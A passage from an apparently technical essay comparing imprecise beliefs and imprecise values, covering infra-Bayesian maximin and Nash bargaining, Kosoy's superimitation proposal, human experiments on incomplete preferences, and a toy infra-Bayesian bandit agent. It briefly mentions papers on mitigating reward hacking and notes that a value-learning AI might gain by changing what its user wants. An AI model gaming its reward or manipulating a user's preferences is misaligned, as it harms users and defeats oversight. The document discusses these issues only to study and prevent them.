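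Averages and regrets depend only on utility differences within each hypothesis, so they need a shared unit but not a shared zero point. Doubling hypothesis 2's utilities doubles the weight of B's advantage under it, which is enough to change the choice.

Scaling the best available option to 1 and the worst to 0 under each hypothesis removes both choices, but it makes the result depend on which options are available. Suppose we add an option worth 0 under hypothesis 1 and 0.1 under hypothesis 2. It is worse than B under both hypotheses, so nobody should want it. But it becomes the worst option under hypothesis 1, which raises B's scaled value there from 0 to 0.4 and breaks the tie in B's favour. We could avoid this with fixed reference points, as in Ann's example, where every utility function assigns 1 to the best consequence and 0 to the worst. That works if the hypotheses agree on which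 consequences are best and worst, and we are willing to assume that the gap between them matters equally under each hypothesis.

Nash bargaining starts from a default and picks the option with the largest product of gains over it. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 under hypothesis 1 and −0.05 under hypothesis 2. A's gains are 0.5 and 0.05, with a product of 0.025, while B's gains are 0.2 and 0.3, with a product of 0.06. Adding a constant to hypothesis 2's utilities also shifts the default, so the gains stay the same. Doubling those utilities doubles both products, so B wins in all three columns. But the choice now depends heavily on the default. If doing nothing were worth −0.25 under hypothesis 2, the products would be 0.125 for A and 0.1 for B, and A would win.

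Kosoy says in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that Nash bargaining can be regarded as a special case of infra-Bayesianism. We can see one connection by taking the square root of the product. For positive gains g₁ and g₂,

√(g₁g₂) = min over t > 0 of ½(t·g₁ + g₂/t).

Each t sets an exchange rate between the two hypotheses' units. Maximising the product is therefore the same as maximin over the averages at every possible exchange rate. For B, the minimum is about 0.245, at t ≈ 1.22. The rule doesn't depend on the original units because the set includes every possible ratio between them.

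The commenter on *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* was interested in a similar approach, which takes non-negative infrafunctions defined only up to a positive multiple and combines them by a geometric average. It extends Nash bargaining and resists "utility monsters", members whose utilities are so large that they dominate any sum. It still needs a zero point, because adding a constant to one of the terms changes the geometric average.

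Infrafunctions also make randomising worthwhile. With the original numbers, choosing A with probability 1/11 and B otherwise guarantees about 0.227, compared with 0.2 for B alone. According to *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, an agent with such values won't want to remove its own randomising, however intelligent it becomes. In this example, though, the best probability depends on the scales. If we raise hypothesis 2's utilities by 0.5, the agent should always choose A.

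### Kosoy's proposal for learning a user's values

Kosoy's alignment proposal, *Physicalist Superimitation*, treats a user's values as unknown facts about the world, as the θ construction does. She describes the proposal as informal and still fairly speculative. A superimitator is an agent that receives another agent's policy and pursues that agent's goals much more effectively.

The "physicalist" part comes from Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. Their hypotheses cover both the results of computations and the physical state of the universe. An operation called the bridge transform determines, roughly, which computations the universe runs. Kosoy explained the purpose in an interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. An ordinary learning agent has to describe the world in terms of its own observations, which makes even simple laws of physics very complicated.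 A physicalist agent instead describes the universe from outside, then searches it for places where its own source code is running.

Superimitation extends the search to the user. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI identifies all the agents in that universe and picks out the user. It discards the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one. It then infers the user's utility function. The AI chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior, evaluating the outcomes under each hypothesis with the utility function of that hypothesis's user.

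Kosoy suggests using cause and effect to identify the user. If the AI is switched on in a room with the user, who reads its output while it watches through a camera, the AI and the user affect each other more quickly and directly than the AI and any other agent do. The AI would imitate the user only as they were before it began to influence them, so it would gain nothing by changing what they want.

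In this proposal, θ is part of each hypothesis. Ann might value c at 0.3 in one hypothesis and at 0.7 in another. Evidence about Ann changes the weights of the hypotheses and so the AI's estimate of her tastes. The hypotheses can be imprecise about facts, but each one has a single utility function. Kosoy's other recent work also places the imprecision in beliefs. For example, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, a paper with Appel, uses models that associate each decision with a convex set of probabilities.

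She has considered the objection that people don't have utility functions. She replies that people who learn they have been irrational often change their behaviour, which suggests that limited resources or noise caused the mistake and that their real preferences are coherent. She also thinks that a person made up of several agents with different goals may still act as one, and that the theory can be extended if the simple model proves inadequate. This is a reasonable start, but it deals with errors better than with gaps in preferences. Ella's lack of a number for c isn't a mistake she would correct on reflection, but a model that gives her a single utility function has to assign one.

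### Inferring the utility function

Kosoy proposes inferring what the user wants by scoring possible utility functions. A function gets credit if the user's policy is good at maximising it and a penalty for every bit needed to describe it. She argues that this answers Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that behaviour alone doesn't reveal a person's preferences. Suppose we say that Ann's only goal is to do exactly what she does. That goal takes about as many bits to describe as her behaviour, so the penalty cancels the credit.

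The score also rules out the explanation that Ann wants the opposite of what she seems to want and always fails to get it, because only goals that she is good at achieving score well. But using the score this way means assuming that people are reasonably successful at getting what they want, which is the kind of outside assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann argued a learner needs.

Kosoy also conjectured that an ideal agent's policy determines its utility function, apart from differences that don't matter locally. She has since noted that the conjecture is false as stated, although other versions may be true. She also points out that even with a true version, the inference would presumably be exact only for a perfect agent, which doesn't need a better imitator. For any other agent, errors in the inferred utility function might cancel out the benefit of the AI's greater ability. She suggests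 giving the AI an advantage that doesn't depend on perfect inference, such as faster hardware.

All of this assumes that the learner knows the user's prior beliefs. Kosoy observes that if the learner has to infer them too, different pairs of prior and utility function can sometimes give the same decision problem. She therefore suggests recovering only their product, which is the function v(s, c) = p(s) · u(c) again, applied to whole histories of actions and observations.

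The product is sufficient for Kosoy's criterion, which is that an aligned AI maximises the user's expected utility according to the user's beliefs. It remains sufficient as evidence comes in, provided that the user's prior covers what the AI might observe, because the AI can drop the histories that the evidence rules out and add up the product over the rest. But the simplest version of superimitation combines the user's utility function with the AI's prior. It therefore has to separate the user's utility function from the user's beliefs, as the assistant did when a specialist gave a different estimate of the husband's chance of recovery.

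Kosoy suggests a refinement in which the AI also infers each possible user's prior and then applies Nash bargaining among the possible users. She says the simple version doesn't facilitate acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents who can't communicate but can reason about each other. Another advantage follows from the Nash bargaining formula, in which each possible user's gains depend only on the product of their prior and utility function, and the units don't matter. However, the default in the bargaining is the policy chosen by the simple version, so the result still depends on a common scale and on separating beliefs from values.

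### Values over computations

A physicalist agent's utility depends on which computations the universe runs. In Kosoy and Appel's original theory, this utility function had to satisfy a *monotonicity principle*, under which the agent can't place a negative value on running a computation. This principle restricts which utility functions the agent can have, whereas the monotonicity of infradistributions concerns how a plan's value changes when the utility of an outcome rises.

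People's values don't seem to fit the monotonicity principle, which rules out placing a negative value on running a computation. If suffering is a computation, for example, someone who wants less suffering places a negative value on running it. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called this apparent conflict the strongest objection to the theory.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she considered three responses. People's values might satisfy the principle after enough reflection, though she thought any account of this would have strange implications. The AI might instead use a theory that gives the user's point of view a special status, which she had only sketched. Or it might translate the user's values into a form that satisfies the principle and ignore the negative ones. She hoped this last option would do little harm, because the AI would have no strong incentive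 to run computations that the user dislikes. But it would also have no reason to stop one that was already running.

A later post, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, gives new definitions that remove the requirement. In her review of the agenda, Kosoy called a proposed solution to the monotonicity problem potentially very important, because the problem had been by far the biggest issue with both the physicalist theory and superimitation. If the new definitions work, a physicalist AI could at least represent Ann's wish for less suffering. It would still have to infer from her behaviour how strongly she holds that wish, and whether the wish is precise enough to have a single strength.

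## Experiments with people and with simulated agents

Whether people's beliefs and tastes are precise enough to be represented by exact numbers is partly an empirical question. Economists have studied it by giving people ways to avoid a choice and recording when they use them. Some of these experiments resemble Ann's comparison of Y with the even chance, which depends only on her beliefs, while others are closer to her comparison of X with the even chance, which depends only on her tastes.

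### Bets on an urn with unknown contents

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, asked 55 participants to choose 21 times between two urns. Urn A held 100 red and black balls in known proportions, and the number of red balls changed by five from one choice to the next. Urn B held 100 red and black balls in proportions known only to the colleague who had filled and sealed it. Participants won €15 if the ball drawn was their chosen colour and nothing otherwise. In each choice, they could also tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", and a fair random device then picked one for them.

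Both urns offer the same two prizes, so this is the bet test with Urn B in place of Y. Someone with an exact probability of winning from Urn B should use the random device at most once, when Urn A offers the same probability. The same goes for someone who follows maximin. If Ann's lowest probability for Urn B is 0.3 and Urn A wins with probability k, a coin toss between them guarantees a 0.15 + 0.5k chance of winning, which is never more than the better of 0.3 and k. Under the unanimity rule, someone with probabilities from 0.33 to 0.47 can't rank the urns when k is 0.35, 0.40 or 0.45, and may use the device all three times.

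Cettolin and Riedl excluded 20 participants who had made an obviously inferior choice at one end of the list, such as turning down an urn with 100 winning balls. Of the other 35, 23% never used the device, 29% used it once and 48% used it more than once. The results were similar with all 55 included.

To see whether people were using the device whenever two options seemed close, Cettolin and Riedl had 50 other participants choose between Urn A and a sure €7.50. Of the 40 they analysed, 90% used the device at most once. They also considered whether some people barely notice small differences in probability, such as between a 35% and a 40% chance. From choices among 33 lotteries, they estimated that only 3 of the 17 repeat users were insensitive enough to explain their behaviour.

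A further experiment raised Urn B's prize to €20. For someone who values money linearly, this moves the range from 0.33–0.47 to about 0.44–0.63. As predicted, participants used the device more often when Urn A's winning probability was 0.55 or 0.60. Average use rose from 2.1 to 2.6 times, but the increase was not statistically significant.

These experiments don't rule out that some people simply like to randomise. Some theories of complete preferences, more general than maximin, allow someone to prefer a coin toss between known and unknown odds to either one. The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), added an experiment to distinguish a liking for randomising from incomplete preferences. According to *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025), participants could pay to randomise, and Cettolin and Riedl took an unwillingness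 to pay anything as a sign of incomplete preferences. Among the participants with the unusual pattern, about half fitted incomplete preferences, about a third fitted a liking for randomising, and the rest fitted both. The clear cases of incomplete preferences are therefore closer to a quarter of all participants than to a half, although someone who can't rank two urns may also just pick one and not be counted.

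### Bets on which shape is larger

Halevy and colleagues also removed tastes from the problem. In each round, their 218 participants saw two shapes and could bet on either being larger. For each bet, they reported the winning probability that would make a lottery equally good, as either a number or a range. If the computer drew a lottery inside the range, a coin toss decided between the lottery and the bet. Participants also chose between the two bets directly, or mixed them in any proportion.

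Suppose someone reports a range of 0.45 to 0.55 for both bets. When the lottery has a 54% chance of winning, she accepts a coin toss between it and the bet on the left shape, although she could have the lottery itself. She does the same with the bet on the right shape. If her preferences were complete and transitive and she liked hedging, she would find an equal mixture of these two coin tosses at least as good as the 54% lottery. But exactly one of the two bets wins, so the mixture wins with probability 0.5 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.52. Because this is lower than 0.54, no such preferences can explain her reports. Halevy and colleagues derive their tests from weaker assumptions, and most of the violations they detect also depend on the direct choice between the bets.

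Participants gave an exact number for both bets in 59% of rounds, and most of these rounds were consistent with a single probability. They gave at least one range in the other 41%, and 43% of those rounds were incompatible with any complete preference that favours hedging.

One comparison separates indifference from an inability to rank. Halevy and colleagues showed participants a pair of squares and a pair of rectangles with almost the same areas. Participants picked the larger shape at similar rates, 58% of the time for the squares and 55% for the rectangles. But for the squares, half valued both bets at exactly 0.5 and 32% gave a range. For the rectangles, which differ in two dimensions, 18% valued both bets at 0.5 and 54% gave a range. A learner that used only people's accuracy would treat the two cases alike.

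Maximin predicts that someone with imprecise beliefs will give each bet an exact value and that the two values will add up to less than 1, as with Ann's 0.3 for Y and 0.3 for Y′. Only 0.5% of rounds fitted this pattern. Halevy and colleagues favour a version of Bewley's model in which people randomise when they can't rank two bets. So a system that learns by maximin should not assume that the people it observes choose that way.

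### Gambles with known odds

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) set out to compare imprecise beliefs with imprecise tastes. Their gambles depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day, three days later, would be a verb. In one pair, gamble F pays $14 if the word is not a verb and $2 if it is, while gamble G pays $9 if it is not and $11 if it is. Someone who cares only about the average payoff prefers F if the probability of a verb is below 5/14, or about 0.36, so she can't rank the two if her probability ranges from 0.3 to 0.5. Someone who is certain that the probability is one third may also struggle to rank them. F then pays $10 on average and G pays $9.67, but she may not know how much she minds F's wider spread.

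The 639 participants in the main sample each compared such gambles in 50 questions. They could prefer either gamble, rank the two "exactly the same" or say they didn't know. Although 39% said at least once that they didn't know, that answer accounted for only about 3% of all comparisons. Participants also reported how probable a verb was and whether they were certain of that number. Of those who were uncertain, 43% had at least one gap in their rankings, compared with 36% of those who were certain. People who reported wider ranges of probability were no more likely to have gaps.

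Nielsen and Rigotti then ran the same experiment with known odds. About 300 new participants saw cards labelled "verb" or "not a verb", from which the experimenters would draw one. The chance of a verb was one third for half of the participants and one half for the others. In this version, 37% had at least one gap, almost the same as before. Across individual questions, gaps were about as common with certain beliefs as with uncertain ones near one third (3.1% and 2.9%), but somewhat rarer with certain beliefs near one half (2.0% against 3.0%). Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that imprecise tastes, here for risk, explain most of the incompleteness. If so, they point out, giving people more information about the odds would be a waste.

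Participants distinguished gaps in their preferences from indifference. When the two gambles were identical, 93% ranked them the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. They tended to report indifference between similar gambles and gaps between very different ones.

Some gaps under known odds may not come from tastes. In another treatment, Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the prizes or wrote them as sums such as 6 + 5x − 2(y + 1). About half of participants couldn't rank gambles with complicated sums, and 36% couldn't rank two gambles that differed only in a hidden prize. Known odds rule out imprecise beliefs about the odds, but participants may still lack a fact about the prizes or not have done the arithmetic. "I don't know" can therefore mean that someone hasn't worked out what a gamble is worth to her, even if her tastes are exact.

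The payment method is also open to criticism. Nielsen and Rigotti told participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes from their answers, ignoring any "don't know", and pick a gamble for them in a question they never saw. Halevy and colleagues object that this doesn't guarantee an incentive to answer truthfully, and that a participant who would rather randomise can't teach the algorithm to do so. Nielsen and Rigotti accept that some people might try to manipulate the algorithm but find no sign of it. For instance, participants made the same choice 86% of the time when they faced the same question under ordinary incentives.

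### What the human results have in common

| Experiment | Odds | Prizes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cettolin and Riedl, two urns | unknown for one urn | the same for both | 48% used the random device more than once |
| Cettolin and Riedl, urn or sure sum | known | different | 10% used it more than once |
| Halevy and colleagues, shapes | unknown | the same for both | ranges that no complete preference favouring hedging explains in about a sixth of rounds |
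| Nielsen and Rigotti, dictionary | unknown | different | 39% had at least one gap |
| Nielsen and Rigotti, cards | known | different | 37% had at least one gap |

The urns and shapes are good evidence that imprecise beliefs can cause gaps on their own, because tastes can't explain gaps with those prizes. The cards are good evidence that gaps remain even when the odds are known. These findings are compatible, and many people may, like Ann, have both kinds of imprecision.

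The two experiments with known odds seem to conflict, with results of 10% and 37%, partly because they counted differently. Cettolin and Riedl looked for repeated use of the device in one ordered list, where it is easy to settle on a switching point. Nielsen and Rigotti counted anyone who gave a single "don't know" in 50 randomly ordered questions about gambles that differed in both payoffs. Each study also used different people for known and unknown odds, so neither can show whether the people with imprecise beliefs are the same ones who have imprecise tastes.

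Other methods give different figures. Nielsen and Rigotti report that 87% of participants in a study by Cubitt and colleagues (2015) said they were unsure of their preference at some point when comparing options in a list. In an experiment by Costa-Gomes and colleagues (2021), 35% paid a small fee to postpone a choice between headsets. But people can have reasons to postpone other than imprecise tastes, as Halevy and colleagues note.

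Forcing people to choose makes their answers less consistent, which matters for value learners trained on forced comparisons. Nielsen and Rigotti also asked participants the 50 questions without the "same" and "don't know" options. Violations of transitivity rose from 1.7% of strict preferences to 4.0% of choices. Under forced choice, participants reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had stated. These reversals were most common on the questions that other participants said they couldn't answer, with correlations of about 0.8. If every reversal indicates a gap in preferences, 98% of participants had incomplete preferences, but some of the reversals could equally be random error.

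*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) also reports incompleteness and intransitivity together, in choices that resemble Karni and Vierø's portfolio problem. This is a problem for the theorems that separate beliefs from tastes, since nearly all of them assume transitivity. The paper notes that a theory that assumes neither completeness nor transitivity is coherent in principle, but nobody has yet put one into the usual framework of mixtures and independence. In the portfolio problem, imprecision in either beliefs or tastes widens the range of acceptable holdings, so a wide range alone doesn't show which of them is imprecise.

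### A working infra-Bayesian agent

Aryal and colleagues presented a proof-of-concept program at a 2026 workshop. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state to track. The program stores only the a-measures at the corners of its set, which are enough to find the lowest expected value of any policy. Updating moves these corners but never adds new ones, so the number stored doesn't grow. In each round, the agent calculates the lowest expected value of every policy on a list, follows the policy for which this value is highest, and updates on what it sees.

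As a check, Aryal and colleagues gave the agent a single a-measure, and its choices exactly matched an ordinary Bayesian agent's in four *two-armed bandits*, problems in which an agent chooses repeatedly between two options, or arms, with unknown chances of a reward. They then used a bandit in which an unknown mechanism could reset the chances every round, within 0.3–0.7 for the first arm and 0.4–0.8 for the second. The agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average of 0.4. It did better in the worst case than Bayesian agents that were certain of one extreme combination of chances. But Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent that spread its probability evenly over the possible combinations would also have chosen the second arm.

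Aryal and colleagues' most informative experiment is the *trap bandit*. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world these are the only outcomes, but in a risky world the 0.7 arm is also a trap that sometimes loses the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm is which but none for whether the world is risky. Aryal and colleagues compared it with "greedy" Bayesian agents, which always take the arm with the highest expected value. Regret is the shortfall from the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

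| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.60 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 0.040 | 9.60 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 0.650 | 609.60 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.60 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 0.015 | 0.40 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, no better than one with the right prior, and much worse than a well-informed Bayesian agent when most worlds were safe. Thompson sampling, a less greedy Bayesian method, still had high regret with the wrong prior (median 595.20).

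The regrets are consistent with a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull and runs of 100 pulls. The trap's expected reward is then 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull and the other arm's is 0.3, so each pull of the trap adds 9.6 to the regret. In a typical risky world, the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the trap once and then avoided it. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4, so a regret of 39.60 means the agent pulled that arm 99 times out of 100. It could not discover its mistake, because that arm gives the same reward in both kinds of world and so provides no evidence about which one the agent is in.

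With the same figures, a Bayesian agent that knows which arm pays better will avoid it whenever it thinks the probability of a risky world is above 4%, since 0.7 − 10 × 0.04 = 0.3. The Bayesian agent in the third row of the table failed because it put that probability below 4% when the true value was 99%. The infra-Bayesian agent's caution in safe worlds is just as sensitive to its initial assumptions. If it had assumed that the probability of a risky world was at most 3%, the better-paying arm would have been worth at least 0.4, and maximin would have chosen it. The experiment therefore compares complete ignorance with one very wrong prior, and there are many sensible positions in between.

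For the question of facts and values, the experiment's main limitation is that the agent knows its rewards, including whether a loss of 1,000 is bad for the person it works for. All its imprecision is about probabilities, so it has no imprecise utilities to confuse with them. The agent also can't be wrong about g, because g is its own return function, so the experiment can't show how such an error would affect its updated beliefs.

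### Agents with uncertain rewards

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent sees a number x and picks a number y, and six reward functions score the choice. Each function is highest along its own curve, and the curves coincide for some values of x and separate for others. The experiment combines the functions with fixed weights from 0.1 to 0.3. These weights work like an exact probability distribution over rewards, so the agent has uncertain values but not imprecise ones. Maximin over the same six functions would instead leave the agent with almost no basis for a choice where the curves are far apart, because every y there scores close to zero on at least one function.

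*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces an agent's reward when uncertainty is high. It measures uncertainty from two sources, disagreement among several learned models and variation in simulated human feedback, and gives each a weight of 0.5. If the method simply adds the two weighted terms, a score of 0.8 from the models and 0 from the feedback has the same effect as the reverse. The total may be enough to make the agent cautious, but the agent can't use it to decide whether to consult a person.

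*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) separates imprecise utilities from imprecise beliefs more clearly. Its agent corrects a faulty reward function using feedback on pairs of policies. When the agent must also learn how its actions affect the world, the analysis adds counts of how often it has tried each action in each situation, and uses them to widen the agent's margins of error. The feedback and the counts are recorded separately, so the agent has the information it would need to decide which to improve.

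*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) covers the opposite case, in which the reward is known but the effects of actions are not. Its algorithm explores only where better knowledge could lead to a higher reward. This is the same idea as checking the state only when the answer could change Ann's best option, except that the paper's setting has no person to ask about values.

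### A direct test

A direct test would make each kind of imprecision matter separately and let the agent choose which to reduce. Li and colleagues' customer-service agents already choose between asking the user and checking a database, but they use exact probabilities. Ann's options would be enough for a version that uses sets of values instead. The agent knows only that p and u(c) each lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Unknown to the agent, the experimenter fixes p at 0.5 and sets u(c) to 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability. In each round, the agent may look at the state or ask the simulated user about c, but not both. The experimenter scores its choice by the user's true utility.

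| Available options | Average gain from looking at the state | Average gain from asking about c |
|---|---|---|
| Y and the even chance | 0.25 | 0 |
| X and the even chance | 0 | 0.1 |

An agent that stores beliefs and utilities separately can get the full gain in both rows, while one that stores only a range for each option has to guess and gets half as much on average.

A strict maximin agent sees no benefit in asking about c, so it could fail the second row even with a perfect record of where its uncertainty comes from. The experimenter could prevent this false negative by telling the agent that the probability of u(c) being 0.7 is between 0.25 and 0.75. Asking then guarantees an expected utility of 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.55, compared with 0.5 for the even chance.

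A second part could use the concert to test the infra-Bayesian update. The agent starts with both forecasts and believes that Ann would hate a cancellation. It hears that the concert is going ahead and updates with g = 0. Then Ann says that she would have enjoyed a free evening. An agent that still has the original forecasts can repeat the update with g = 1 and bring the hat. An agent that has kept only the updated a-measures no longer has the cancellation probabilities needed to apply the correction, so it will keep bringing the umbrella.

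The first part would also work with human participants in place of the agent's user. Bets on shapes could stand in for Y, and unfamiliar goods for X. The same people would face both kinds of choice, with a chance to measure the shapes or try the goods before choosing. An experimenter could then see whether those who can't rank the bets want to measure the shapes, and whether those who can't rank the goods want to try them.
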